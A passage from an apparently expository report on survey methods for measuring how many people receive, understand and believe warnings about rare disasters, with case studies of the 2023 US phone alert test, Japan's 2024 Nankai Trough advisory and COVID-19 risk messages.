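The formula also assumes that unexposed people claim the real warning as often as the whole sample claims the foil, which may be wrong. Suppose 43% of people were truly exposed, and avid news followers, who make up most of the exposed, claim the foil 30% of the time while everyone else claims it 10% of the time. Then about 19% of the sample claims the foil, about 44% claims the real warning, and the formula estimates exposure at 36%. Comparing foil rates between heavy and light news users gives some idea of the problem. Using several foils does too, because a foil that resembles a real bulletin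 will attract honest mistakes.

The correction also makes the estimate less precise. If 1,000 people answer about the real warning and another 1,000 about the foil, the margin of error is about five percentage points for the corrected 43%, compared with three for the raw 50%, even if the detection rate is known exactly. If the true share is very small, chance can make the estimate negative. Interviewers should also tell respondents afterwards that the foil was invented, so that the survey doesn't spread a false warning.

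### The nationwide phone alert of October 2023

Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) is the US system for sending official warnings to mobile phones. Cell towers broadcast the message to every enabled phone in an area. Phones don't confirm receipt, so the sender can learn how many people it reached only by asking people.

FEMA's alerting office sponsored a survey to measure exposure to the test of October 4, 2023. RAND's *Alerting the Nation* (2024) explains that researchers fielded it immediately after the test and asked about receipt, awareness of the system and opting out. According to *Do Wireless Emergency Alerts Really Reach the Public*, an episode of the podcast The Alerting Authority with Rachel Steratore and Andy Parker of RAND, about 91% of adults with working cell phones received the test message. Douvinet and colleagues report a sample of 80,171 respondents.

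Receipt varied with geography, type of device, age and carrier, and The Alerting Authority lists rural residents among those the test missed. The 91% excludes adults without a working phone. If they made up 3% of adults (an invented figure), the test would have reached about 88% of all adults.

Two other measurements gave similar figures. CTA (2023), a poll by the Consumer Technology Association, a trade body, found that 95% of US adults received or heard the same alert by phone. That percentage is of all adults, which should lower it, but "heard" may include people who noticed a colleague's phone go off, who would also count as exposed. A year earlier, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ran 38 local tests and collected almost 12,000 responses from volunteers. Of those in the target areas, 91.1% received the alert. People who volunteer to report on an alert are presumably expecting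 it, so this figure may overstate how well the system works.

All of these rest on self-reports, which the news research gives reason to distrust. The inflation is probably small here, because RAND's researchers collected answers within hours and a loud tone on one's own phone is hard to confuse with anything else. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of people who missed the alert claim to have received it and 98% of those who received it say so. Correcting for these errors changes 91% to about 92%. The same correction could halve a figure for a warning published in a newspaper years ago.

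The 91% is less reliable as a forecast of how many people a real local alert would reach. Phone users can switch off every class of WEA message except national alerts, and the test went out as a national alert. Douvinet and colleagues report that 17% of the survey's respondents said they had opted out of alerts. If all of them had switched off the type of alert being sent, and it reached 91% of everyone else, it would reach about 76% of people overall. This is a pessimistic bound, since someone who opted out of missing-child alerts may have left tornado warnings on.

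### Being reached and paying attention

Someone whose phone receives an alert in a coat pocket could read the warning but has not yet been exposed to it. The number of people whose phones receive an alert is therefore an upper limit on the number exposed. Interviewers can find out how much lower actual exposure is by asking whether the phone received the alert, whether the respondent read it, and when.

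Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, surveyed people in Boulder, Colorado, after a severe flood there and found signs that some recipients did not read the alerts right away. About a third of the population was already checking local media before the first phone alert, and almost 50% was doing so within 15 minutes of it. Some of that rise may have been due to the rain or to neighbours, so it is not a clean measure of how many people the alert prompted to check. Over a quarter of recipients thought the message was not meant for them. An investigator should count them as exposed because they received the warning, even though they disregarded it.

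A disability can keep someone from noticing or reading an alert that their phone has received. A deaf person may miss the tone, and a blind person may struggle with the text if her phone doesn't read it aloud, as Georgia Tech researchers pointed out when they studied the same 2023 test. For its *Access Survey Report* (2023), the Partnership for Inclusive Disaster Strategies gathered accounts of such barriers from 421 people. The accounts help show what goes wrong, but a sample of this kind can't give a national rate.

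### What predicts exposure

People can be exposed to an alert only if someone sends it. e-mc2.gr's *What Happens When Emergency Alerts Don't Alert Everyone* cites a CBS News finding that when Hurricane Helene hit western North Carolina, 29 counties with storm-related deaths did not send alerts through FEMA's system. Residents' traits cannot explain why they received no alerts through that system.

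Device ownership and settings matter next, and the data on settings are clearest. American phones receive WEA messages unless the owner turns them off, and about one in six adults says they have done so. The share was below 5% in six states and reached 29.5% in Texas. Douvinet and colleagues note that opt-out rates tended to rise with the number of missing-child alerts, though not reliably everywhere. Far fewer people take part when they must sign up. University of Colorado Boulder scientists, cited in an e-mc2.gr article, found that only four in ten Colorado residents had opted in to local alerts. Phone type also plays some part, since older models and some subsidized ones may handle alerts less well, which affects poorer people most.

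The Colorado scientists attribute the gap largely to people not knowing that the alerts exist, particularly in communities with language barriers. Saragosa, where the tornado warnings went out on English-language radio, is an extreme case of the same problem. Neither example gives a general estimate of how much language barriers reduce exposure.

It is harder to say how age and media use predict exposure, because the results depend on how exposure is measured. Vraga et al. (2020), in *Who Is Exposed to News*, found that self-reports and behavioural measures produce different pictures of the news audience. In Prior's figures, about 35% of 18-to-34-year-olds said they had watched network news on a given day, while Nielsen measured under 5%. A campaigner relying on the survey data might buy time on the evening news to reach young adults, very few of whom would be watching.

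Time of day should affect exposure, since people sleep and some switch off their phones, but a test held at 2:20 p.m. Eastern time can't measure exposure at 3 a.m. Evidence on social ties is mostly indirect. The National Academies report that socially isolated groups are more likely to respond late to a warning or not at all, but this doesn't establish that they are less likely to receive it. Isolated people might respond late because nobody passed the warning on or because nobody helped them act on it.

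People who already care about a hazard look for news of it. OPB's article links high enrolment in rural Oregon to the floods and landslides that are more common there, although duplicate sign-ups make the size of the effect uncertain. Prior interest may matter even more for a hazard nobody has lived through, because no past event has prompted other people to sign up.

### Asking about worries

The most misleading measure of exposure comes from the question "What worries you most about the future?", which many surveys ask for other reasons. An analyst may treat the people who name a particular catastrophe as the people who have heard of it. But to give that answer, a respondent must also believe in the risk to some degree and worry about it more than everyday problems such as rent, so the measure undercounts exposure.

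Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 600 have heard a tsunami warning, 200 of those believe it, and 40 of those worry about it more than anything else. Asking residents what worries them most would yield 4%, although 60% have heard the warning. An official who mistakes the 4% for awareness will print more notices, even though 400 people have already heard the warning and don't believe it. The question undercounts exposure most when a warning spreads widely but convinces few people. Jain's poll on AI found a large drop at the last step alone, from believing the warning to treating it as a priority.

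The opposite error can also occur, since someone may worry about a tsunami because of a film rather than a warning. A better opening question is "What dangers have you heard scientists or officials warn about, whether or not you agree with them?" The interviewer should ask it before naming the hazard and ask about worry later.

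## Measuring comprehension and what predicts it

Someone who has heard a warning may still misunderstand what it was about. To measure comprehension, an interviewer has to ask about the content and score the answers. Many surveys instead rely on people's own reports of whether they understood, which costs less and tends to produce higher estimates of comprehension.

### Asking people whether they understood

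In August 2024 Japan's weather agency issued its first advisory about a possible megaquake in the Nankai Trough, an undersea plate boundary off the Pacific coast. Shizuoka, one of the prefectures at risk, then surveyed 5,890 residents online. In the survey report, *南海トラフ地震臨時情報（巨大地震注意）に関する県民意識調査結果* (2024), 66.1% said they knew about this type of bulletin and roughly understood it. Another 25.3% had heard of it but did not know its content, and 8.5% had never heard of it.

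The 66.1% measures confidence, so it includes both people who understood the bulletin and people who wrongly thought they did. The second group can be large, as it was with the Parkfield earthquake brochure. The 25.3% is easier to trust, because people have little reason to falsely claim ignorance. Self-ratings are therefore better for identifying people who know they didn't understand than for counting people who did.

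### Questions with right and wrong answers

In a paraphrase test, the interviewer asks the respondent to explain the warning in her own words, as if to a friend. Coders mark the answer against a list of points. For a tsunami notice at a beach, the list might have four points: the wave, the people in danger, the low odds on any given day, and the instruction to walk uphill without waiting for a siren. The test reveals misreadings that nobody thought to ask about. But it is slow, and two coders may disagree about whether "get away from the water" means the same as "walk uphill".

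True-false questions are quick to mark, but respondents who don't know the answers will still get about half right by guessing. For example, the quiz in the Cabinet Office's *Learn more about Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information* begins with the false claim that science can now accurately predict the timing, location and magnitude of earthquakes, and that this led to the launch of the bulletins. In fact, the bulletins report a raised probability of an earthquake without predicting one. If 75% of respondents answer correctly and everyone who doesn't know guesses, only 50% know the answer, because half of the other 50% guess right. A "don't know" option reduces guessing. Some people will also know the answer from school, so it helps to ask the same questions of a group that never saw the warning.

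Scenario questions ask people to apply what they read. For example, a question might read, "You are on the beach, the ground shakes for a minute, and no siren sounds. What should you do, according to the notice?" A swimmer who expects a siren would get this question wrong even after correctly answering one about flooding. Maps can also be used to test this. *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings* (Fields, 2025) reviews studies in which people looking at a tornado warning map took the centre of the warned area for the most dangerous spot, although the danger is much greater along the edge nearest the tornado.

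With all of these formats, researchers have to mark answers against what the warning said, even if the warning proved wrong. The Parkfield earthquake came years late, but a resident who could repeat the scientists' odds and deadline had understood that part of the brochure. A neighbour who thought the scientists expected it after 2000 had misread the brochure, even though the earthquake did come after 2000. The wording of the question also matters. "What did the scientists say the chance was?" tests comprehension, whereas "What do you think the chance is?" measures belief, because respondents give their own probability.

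### What the Nankai Trough advisory meant

Japan's August 2024 megaquake advisory is a good case for measurement because several teams surveyed the public about it within weeks and the official odds are known. On August 8, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off Miyazaki in southern Japan, inside the zone that the Japan Meteorological Agency watches for signs of a far larger one. Two and a half hours later, the agency issued the advisory, the lower of two alert levels in a system that dates from 2019. In its notice, reproduced in symposium material from Waseda University, the agency described a new large earthquake as relatively more likely than in normal times, and explained in a footnote that this did not mean one would certainly happen in any particular period. The government asked people to continue their daily lives for about a week while rechecking their earthquake preparations. No megaquake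 had occurred when it ended this request on August 15.

The odds behind "relatively more likely" were small. In slides on the public's reaction (*南海トラフ地震臨時情報における住民の反応*), Naoya Sekiya (関谷), who directs the University of Tokyo's disaster information research centre, gives them as a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. Ohtani and Hayashi, in *2024年8月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報の効果*, cite the government's guideline, which puts the chance of a magnitude 8 class earthquake within a week of such a trigger at about 0.4%, or 1 in 250.

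A correct reading would therefore have been roughly: "A huge earthquake is about four times as likely this week as in a normal week, but it almost certainly won't happen this week. I should check my supplies and my escape route, and otherwise live as usual." Sekiya notes that the worst case could kill 200,000 people or more, so preparing makes sense even when the probability is low. Multiplying 200,000 by 0.4% gives 800 expected deaths for the week, against 200 in a normal week. Both figures are too high, because most magnitude 8 earthquakes would fall well short of the worst case, but the expected toll is still four times that of a normal week.

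### What people took from it

Sekiya's team surveyed 9,400 members of an online panel from August 9 to 11, 200 from each of the 47 prefectures. His colleague Shinya Yasumoto repeated the survey in November and reported preliminary results in *南海トラフ地震臨時情報における住民の反応、フォローアップ調査（3か月後の現状と今後の行動意図）*. Ohtani, of the Geological Survey of Japan, and Hayashi, of Kansai University, surveyed 3,200 people in eight prefectures from August 20 to 22, just after the advisory ended, and analysed the 2,800 outside Tokyo. They left out people who had not heard of the advisory, so their percentages apply only to people who had.

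Two other teams also studied how people received the warning. *How the Media Should Prepare for Nankai Trough Earthquakes* (Yamamoto, Furusawa and Nakayama, 2025) describes an online survey by the broadcaster NHK's research institute, which then discussed the media's role with journalists who cover disasters. Takeo, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *2024年8月南海トラフ地震臨時情報に関するアンケート調査とその結果*, compared seismologists, people in related professions and the general public. Such comparisons help in marking comprehension questions. If seismologists also disagree about an answer, the problem is probably in the question or the warning, and it would be unfair to mark the public down for it.

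About 81% of the August respondents had heard of the advisory. The table sets out how well people grasped each part of its content.

| Part of the content | Official version | Result | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could happen | A huge earthquake is more likely than usual | 19% took the advisory for a prediction and 6% were unsure | Yasumoto, people in the designated area who had heard of it |
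| To whom | 707 municipalities in the designated area | 50% of residents knew they lived in it | Sekiya, everyone in the designated area |
| How likely | About 0.4% within a week | 31% chose 0.1% or 1% | Ohtani and Hayashi, people in seven prefectures who had heard of it |
| What to do | Recheck preparations and carry on with daily life | 66% remembered the first, just under half the second | Yasumoto, people in the designated area who had heard of it |

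People were best at identifying the type of message and worst at identifying the number. The November figures may slightly overstate comprehension, because some of those who had paid least attention had probably forgotten the advisory by then and so were not counted. Only about 30% of residents in the designated part of Kanagawa knew they lived in the area, compared with around 70% in prefectures such as Kochi and Miyazaki.

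### Reading the probability answers

Ohtani and Hayashi asked respondents to recall how likely they had thought a big earthquake was within a week when they learned of the advisory. Each answer option also gave the probability as a frequency, so "1%" was explained as one earthquake for every hundred advisories. They had asked a different sample a similar question in July 2023, when the advisory was still hypothetical.

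| Chance of a big earthquake within a week | July 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 100% | 11% | 3% |
| About 80% | 21% | 7% |
| About 50% | 30% | 20% |
| About 25% | 16% | 13% |
| About 10% | 10% | 20% |
| About 1% | 5% | 16% |
| About 0.1% | not offered | 15% |
| No chance | 6% | 6% |

The share choosing 50% or more fell from 62% to 30%. The new 0.1% option could explain some of the fall, since people give lower answers on longer scales. But even if everyone who chose 0.1% would otherwise have chosen 50% or more, the share would have been 44%, still well below 62%.

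Hindsight is harder to rule out. By August 20 it was clear that no earthquake had followed, and Ohtani and Hayashi suspect that some respondents reported their current view as their original one. The University of Tokyo survey, which ran during the advisory week, is consistent with this. In that survey, 37% of respondents gave a figure of 50% or higher, 15% gave one below 10%, and 19% gave none. The two surveys used different samples and answer formats, so the gap between 37% and 30% only roughly indicates the size of the effect.

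Sekiya also reports that three out of four people in the designated area who had heard the advisory thought an earthquake would happen where they lived. Of everyone in the area who had heard it, 44% expected an earthquake that was "not big" and 33% expected a big one. Small earthquakes are common in Japan, so people who expected one may still have understood the advisory correctly.

"Big" is ambiguous as well. On the same day, the agency also said that an earthquake of similar size follows a major one in 10% to 20% of cases, and told people in strongly shaken areas to be careful for about a week. A Miyazaki resident who answered "about 10%" may have been thinking of that notice and counting another magnitude 7 as big. If only 0.1% and 1% are accepted as correct, 31% of Ohtani and Hayashi's respondents pass, and accepting 10% too raises the share to 51%. Asking about "an earthquake of magnitude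 8 or more" would have avoided the problem, at least for people who know the scale.

These probability questions did not strictly test comprehension, because they all asked what people thought rather than what officials had said. According to Ohtani and Hayashi, the agency and the newspapers repeated throughout the week that the odds were about one in several hundred. A resident could have known this and still answered 50% because she distrusted seismologists.

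### "Carry on with daily life"

Newspapers focused on inaction. Jiji Press' *8割認知も2割「行動せず」 南海トラフ臨時情報* (2024) reported that 83.0% of people in the affected prefectures had heard of the advisory and that 21.0% of those had taken no particular action. Sekiya's later slides, which sorted respondents by postcode, give 20% inside the designated area and 26% outside it. In Ohtani and Hayashi's survey, the figure was 24.7%.

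Sekiya told Jiji that people may have absorbed the permission to carry on with daily life more strongly than the call for caution, and he blamed an ambiguous message. Yasumoto's recall figures don't fit that explanation very well, since more people remembered the instruction to recheck their preparations. But the figures date from three months later, and people can remember an instruction without giving it much weight.

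Yasumoto (安本, 2026) later analysed the November survey in *令和６年８月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報発表に伴う住民の反応と課題*, including how people who had heard the official advice reacted to it. In the designated area, 33% felt uneasy about whether it was all right to live as usual, 26% didn't know exactly what to do, and 10% thought nothing would happen. A sizeable group seems to have found the two instructions contradictory and felt anxious about being told they could live normally.

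Inaction is a poor measure of comprehension, because a household that had checked its supplies the week before could understand the advisory fully and do nothing more. In practice, though, households that were already prepared were the most likely to act. Among people in the designated area who had secured most of their furniture beforehand, 68% checked it after the advisory, while only 3.5% of those who had secured none did anything about their furniture. People with emergency water were also more than three times as likely to buy water as people who had none.

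The word "recheck" may be part of the reason, since more than half of those who had heard the advisory had no secured furniture to recheck. In the designated area, 14% of those who had heard the advice said they didn't know what "everyday preparations" meant. Ohtani and Hayashi propose asking people to strengthen their preparations as far as they can without disrupting daily life, which would give the unprepared something to do. Nobody has tested that wording, and many of the unprepared may have understood the original and decided not to act.

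### When one word has two meanings

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain's National Health Service told people over 70 that they were "at increased risk from coronavirus", meaning that they were more likely to become severely ill if they caught the virus. *Ambiguity and Unintended Inferences About Risk Messages for COVID-19* (Holford, Juanchich and Sirota, 2022) describes five studies, each with between 396 and 474 people, that tested whether the British public understood the message that way. Respondents were asked whether being at higher risk meant a greater chance of carrying the virus, of catching it, or of ending up in hospital with it. They could say yes to more than one.

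In the first three studies, about 95% of people said yes when asked about hospital, the intended meaning, but 56%, 55% and 60% also said yes when asked about catching the virus. Asking only about hospital would have made comprehension look near-perfect. Comprehension tests need to include likely misreadings as well as the correct reading.

In the first study, people who misread "risk" as including infection put an older adult's chance of catching the virus within 30 days at 47% on average, compared with 33% among those who did not. This doesn't show that the phrase caused the difference, since people who already believed that older people catch viruses more easily might have read the message that way. Holford and colleagues also compared people who saw the message with people who did not and found no consistent effect on their estimates, perhaps because everyone had seen the phrase many times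 by then.

The fifth study used an invented virus, "Xora", and randomly assigned people to see no message, a vague message that men were at increased risk, or a clearer message that they were at increased risk of severe symptoms. Of those who saw the vague message, 74% said that risk meant infection, compared with 19% of those who saw the clearer one. People who saw the vague message put men's chance of catching the virus about 16 percentage points above women's. With the clearer message the gap was about 3 points, much the same as with no message.

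Clarifying the message in the same way did little to correct misreadings about the real disease. In February 2021, nearly a year into the pandemic, 53% of people who saw the original COVID-19 message thought it was about infection, compared with 46% of those who saw a clearer version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Holford and colleagues suggest that a year of vague messages had entrenched this misreading. If so, it is very important that the first version of a warning is clear.

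The results also show that whether an answer is marked correct depends on what the sender meant. "At increased risk from coronavirus" can reasonably mean "more likely to catch it", and that reading is wrong only because the health service intended something else. When half the audience makes the same mistake, the wording is usually at fault. Warnings about rare catastrophes are often ambiguous in the same way. "The risk from tsunamis" could mean the chance that a tsunami strikes or the chance that a resident dies in one.

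### Small probabilities and words like "unlikely"

Small probabilities are hard to report as well as to understand. If an interviewer accepts only whole percentages, a respondent who correctly remembers 0.4% has to choose between zero, which denies the risk, and 1%, which is two and a half times too high. Many people also seem to say 50% when they mean that they don't know. In the University of Tokyo survey, 16% of answers fell between 50% and 59%, more than in any other range.

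Relative and absolute figures can give quite different impressions of the same fact. The Nankai risk rose fourfold, which was an increase of 0.3 percentage points. A respondent who remembers only "four times" has understood part of the message but may picture an enormous risk, while one who remembers only "under 1%" may see no reason for an announcement. A fair comprehension test therefore includes questions about both figures.

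The period matters just as much. A chance of 1 in 1,000 in an ordinary week sounds negligible, but if it stayed constant it would add up to about 5% in a year and 79% in thirty years. Someone who gives the "about 80%" from a thirty-year forecast as the answer for one week has remembered the number correctly but applied it to the wrong period, and will seem to vastly overestimate the risk.

Describing a risk in words spares readers the arithmetic but is less precise. The agency's phrase was "relatively higher" than usual, and 22% of respondents in the University of Tokyo survey agreed that they knew no more after being told this. The Japanese word for "caution" in the advisory's name is also imprecise. Sekiya observes that it sounds mild in the name of a weather advisory but serious in the legal term for a duty of care, so companies might understandably have chosen the stricter sense.

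"Unlikely" is vaguer still. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for any probability up to 33%, and reserves "exceptionally unlikely" for 1% or less, but ordinary readers don't have this scale in mind. If the beach notice calls a tsunami unlikely, one reader may think of 1 in 5 and another of 1 in 10,000, and both would pass a true-false item on whether the notice says "unlikely". Researchers can only mark readers' estimates right or wrong if the sender has defined a range for the word, and in that case the sender might as well print the range next to it.

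### Message length and specificity

Short alerts leave things out, as the work on 90-character phone messages showed. In *Designing Effective Tsunami Messages*, Sutton, Vos and colleagues (2018) tried to measure the effect of these omissions. They recruited 401 adults, nearly all Californians, and asked them to imagine being on holiday on the coast at Humboldt when a tsunami warning arrived by phone. Each person saw one of four versions, chosen at random. The first was a real National Weather Service warning from March 2011. The second revised it to name the towns in danger, describe what the waves could do and spell out how to respond. The third condensed the main points to 140 characters, and the last split the revised text into eleven messages of that length.

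| Version | People | Understanding (1 to 6) | Belief (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 2011 warning | 113 | 4.73 | 4.68 |
| Revised warning | 111 | 4.95 | 5.05 |
| Single 140-character message | 93 | 4.27 | 4.61 |
| Revised warning in eleven parts | 84 | 4.82 | 4.89 |

The version people saw accounted for 5% of the variation in understanding and 2% of the variation in belief. The single short message did significantly worse on understanding than each of the others. Going by the published means, it scored about 0.6 standard deviations below the revised warning on understanding and about 0.4 below it on belief. Sutton and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in belief when they compared the versions pair by pair. The evidence that length affects understanding is therefore stronger than the evidence that it affects belief.

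The evidence on specificity is weaker. People understood the revised warning only slightly better than the real one, and the difference could be due to chance. Splitting the text into eleven parts did no detectable harm, but everyone received all the parts in order, which a phone network can't guarantee.

Participants rated their own understanding of what had happened, what the risks were, what to do and other points, but the study didn't test it. The short message may have left people feeling uninformed without leading them to any mistake, or the longer ones may have made them overconfident. Sutton and colleagues did ask how many minutes people thought they had before they should start to act, and could have scored the answers against the timing in each message. The average answer ranged from 126 minutes for the revised warning to 174 for the short one. The belief scale is also flawed because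 one of its three items asked whether people believed they should move to high ground immediately, which mixes accepting a fact with accepting advice.

### Prior knowledge, number skills and language

Sekiya found that before August 8, only 10% of residents in the designated area knew in any detail what the bulletins were, and 53% had never heard of them. People seem to have misread the advisory less in places with more prior knowledge. Yasumoto found that relatively few people in Kochi and Wakayama took it for a prediction, and these are also among the prefectures where most residents knew that they lived in the designated area. But a comparison of a few prefectures can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of other differences between them, such as how much local television covered the advisory.

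Local officials' knowledge probably matters too, since residents turn to them for explanations. Jiji Press' *市町村「制度認知せず」12% 南海トラフ臨時情報* (2024) reported that, in a Cabinet Office survey of municipalities in the designated area, 12.8% of those that replied had not known what the system involved or how to respond. More than 60% had been unsure what to do. Incorrect prior knowledge can also hinder comprehension, as the failed correction of the COVID-19 message suggests.

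Number skills may predict comprehension, since a person who can't tell whether 1 in 250 is more or less than 1 in 1,000 can't grasp what changed on August 8. Ohtani and Hayashi did not test arithmetic, so we can't tell from their survey whether the people who answered 50% were weaker at it. Weak arithmetic is unlikely to explain most of the high answers, though, because the share choosing 50% or more halved between 2023 and 2024, and the public's arithmetic can't have improved that much in a year. Adding two or three short arithmetic questions to a survey would let researchers separate people who misread the number from people who never saw it.

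Translation can change a warning's meaning. In Japanese, the two alert levels have different names, and August's alert was the lower one, which the researchers translate as "advisory". An English notice on okayama-japan.jp (2024) called it a "warning for a major earthquake", which sounds like the higher level. A foreign resident could have understood this notice correctly and still been wrong about which alert the agency had issued. Interviewers therefore need to record which version each respondent read. Few studies could detect this problem, because they admit only people who speak the main language. Sutton and colleagues required English, and the Parkfield questionnaire was available only in English.

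## Measuring belief in a rare catastrophe and what predicts it

A beachgoer who can repeat the tsunami notice correctly may still not accept it, so an interviewer has to ask for her own view. But "Do you believe the notice?" can be understood in several ways. She might answer based on whether she thinks the engineers who wrote it are honest, whether a wave could ever reach the beach, or how she feels when she swims there.

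### Five things that surveys merge

| What the answer measures | A question that measures it alone |
|---|---|
| Sincerity of the source | Do the engineers who wrote the notice think it is true? |
| Possibility | Could a large tsunami ever flood this beach? |
| Probability | What is the chance that one will flood it in the next 12 months? |
| Worry | How often in the past month have you worried about a tsunami? |
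| Personalization | If one did flood the beach, would you or your home be in danger? |

People can combine trust in the source, acceptance that the event is possible, an estimate of its probability, worry and a sense of personal exposure in almost any way. A retired sailor thinks the engineers warning of a tsunami are honest but wrong, because he is sure the reef would stop any wave. A hotel owner suspects the council of exaggerating to win money for a sea wall, yet she accepts that a tsunami could happen. A shopkeeper accepts it too, but he has no idea how likely it is and won't give a number. A geology student agrees with an estimate of 1 in 500 a year and never worries about it, while a boy who has seen a disaster film lies awake even though he says it couldn't happen here. A fisherman doubts that a wave will come, but he knows his hut would be the first building destroyed. The only firm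 logical link is that anyone who gives a probability above zero has to accept that the event is possible.

Accepting the content of a warning means believing that the event is possible and has roughly the stated probability. A survey that counted the boy as a believer because he is frightened, and the hotel owner as a disbeliever because she distrusts the council, would misclassify both of them. Its total number of believers would still be correct because the two errors cancel.

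### Asking for a small probability

The probability question is the hardest of the five to ask, because an accurate answer may be far below 1%. Most surveys ask for a percentage, which is a familiar format, but whole numbers allow no answer between zero and 1%, as with the Nankai Trough odds.

Asking "1 in how many?" lets people report small probabilities. But the format will confuse some of them, because a bigger number means a smaller risk. A person in a hurry may think that 1 in 1,000 is worse than 1 in 500.

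Ordered categories avoid this by listing the options, for example 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, less than that, and no chance at all. However, someone with no firm view may pick the middle, assuming the investigator put the sensible answers there. Investigators can check for this by giving half the sample a list that runs down to 1 in 10 million. If the typical answer drops, the list is influencing people's answers.

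The interviewer can also ask the respondent to compare the event with a known risk. For example, an American's chance of dying in a road accident in a given year is roughly 1 in 8,000. The interviewer asks whether a large tsunami this year is more or less likely than that, then repeats the question with more common or rarer events until two of them bracket the answer. The respondent never has to produce a number, but the method relies on her knowing how common the other events are. If she greatly overestimates the risk of dying on the road, the investigator will underestimate how likely she thinks the tsunami is.

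An answer of 50% needs a follow-up question in every format, because many people seem to use it for "I don't know". If 100 of 1,000 respondents do this, they alone add five percentage points to the average. The interviewer can ask whether the respondent meant equal odds or had no idea. Even people who do mean 50% differ over how likely that is. In *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, a review of research on warnings, Mileti and Peek (2000) note that some people take a 50% probability as almost certain and others as relatively unlikely.

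An answer of zero is also ambiguous, because people who think the chance is 1 in 10,000 often round it down. Some people who answer zero think the event is impossible, and others think it is too unlikely to worry about. Asking "Impossible, or just very unlikely?" separates the two groups.

### How a few high answers move the average

Suppose eleven residents estimate the chance of a large tsunami in the next year, which the notice puts at 0.2%, or 1 in 500. Their answers, invented for this example, are 0%, 0%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 10% and 50%.

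| Invented example | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven answers | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Without the person who said 50% | 1.3% | 0.15% |
| All eleven, rounded to whole percentages | 5.7% | 0% |

The median, or middle answer, matches the notice exactly. The mean is almost 29 times higher, mostly because of one person's answer. A newspaper could truthfully report that residents put the risk at 5.7% on average, although nine of the eleven gave 1% or less. Rounding the answers leaves the mean unchanged but lowers the median to zero, so the typical resident appears to see no risk.

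The mean can fall even when most people raise their estimates. Suppose the town repeats the warning, the person who said 50% lowers their estimate to 10%, and everyone else doubles theirs. Eight people now think a tsunami is more likely than before, and two still say zero. The median doubles to 0.4%, but the mean falls from 5.7% to 3.3%, so an analyst who looked only at the mean would conclude that the warning had reassured people.

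Medians can mislead too. If 40% of a town put the chance at 1 in 5 and everyone else said zero, the median would be zero despite the large group of believers. A safer approach is to publish the share of people whose estimates are at or above each of several levels, such as 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

### Likelihood, worry and severity before and after a warning

An experiment in Germany shows why investigators should keep answers to different questions separate. Rahn, Tomczyk and Schmidt (2020), in *Storms, Fires, and Bombs*, surveyed 614 people between May and December 2019 and randomly assigned each to one of five hazards. Participants read a short description of their hazard and rated it. They then read a past warning from German authorities, laid out as it would appear in NINA, the government's warning app, and rated the hazard again.

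The study measured likelihood, the chance of being affected in the future, on a scale from 0 to 100%. It measured worry and severity (how serious the consequences would be) on scales from 1 to 5. Rahn's (2022) dissertation *Warnung der Bevölkerung*, which includes the study, reports the averages before and after the warning.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Worry | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather | 55.8% → 58.5% | 2.40 → 2.55 | 2.84 → 2.76 |
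| Act of violence | 34.1% → 36.2% | 2.25 → 2.44 | 3.85 → 3.77 |
| Emergency number out of service | 29.1% → 32.8% | 2.28 → 2.40 | 3.21 → 3.01 |
| Major fire | 32.6% → 33.8% | 1.96 → 2.22 | 3.70 → 3.43 |
| Unexploded Second World War bomb | 36.2% → 38.5% | 1.92 → 2.12 | 2.26 → 2.42 |
| All five | 37.8% → 40.2% | 2.16 → 2.34 | 3.14 → 3.06 |

Ratings of likelihood and worry rose in every group, while ratings of severity fell slightly in all but the bomb group. In the fire group, worry rose by 0.26 and severity fell by 0.27, so an index that averaged the two would have shown almost no change.

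The rises are weak evidence. After adjusting for age, gender and previous experience, Rahn and colleagues found only one significant change across the whole sample, a fall in the negative emotions people expected to feel if the hazard occurred. The study also had no group that answered twice without reading a warning, so answering the same questions again could have caused some of the changes.

Rahn and colleagues suggest that the warnings reassured people by telling them what to do. The bomb warning ordered people to evacuate and left them little choice, which might be why perceived severity rose in that case. If this explanation is right, warnings about catastrophes that individuals can do little about may affect people more like the bomb warning did than the fire warning. However, the study didn't vary the advice separately from the hazard.

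Anxious participants gave the clearest evidence that worrying about a hazard differs from thinking it likely. Those with high trait anxiety (a general tendency to feel anxious) worried more about their hazard and thought it more severe, but did not think it more likely. A poll that used worry to measure belief would therefore partly measure temperament.

The likelihood answers also show the weaknesses of the percentage format. The question didn't specify a time period, and an average estimate of 34% for the chance of being affected by a planned attack seems high over any period. Individual answers had a standard deviation of about 25 points, so few people gave an answer close to the average.

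Warnings don't always raise worry. In *Warning Messages in Crisis Communication*, Rahn, Tomczyk and colleagues (2021) asked 155 people the same questions before and after they read an official warning about COVID-19. The survey ran from March 13 to 27, 2020, as Germany was closing public institutions. Average worry fell from 2.93 to 2.68, and people's average estimate of their chance of being affected fell from 61% to 60%. They had presumably already heard a great deal about the virus, and the message also listed what the authorities were doing.

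### Trust in the source

Wachinger and colleagues, in a review cited in *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, found that personal experience and existing trust in authorities and experts had the greatest effect on how people perceive natural hazards. People disagree about whom to trust, so Mileti and Peek recommend that warnings come from a mix of scientists, public officials and reputable organizations.

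Wei and Zhang (2026), in *The influence of disaster knowledge, official trust, and sources of warning information*, used a survey on the Chinese island of Hainan to study how trust works. Typhoon Yagi struck the island on September 6, 2024, and 517 residents answered an online questionnaire about typhoons between October and January. Wei and Zhang fitted a path model similar to the one for Parkfield. The warning information score covered five sources: government, official news media, self-published media, friends and family, and neighbours.

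| Estimated path to risk perception | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Official trust | 0.467 |
| Disaster knowledge | 0.331 |
| Warning information, directly | −0.031 (not significant) |
| Warning information, through trust and knowledge | 0.211 |

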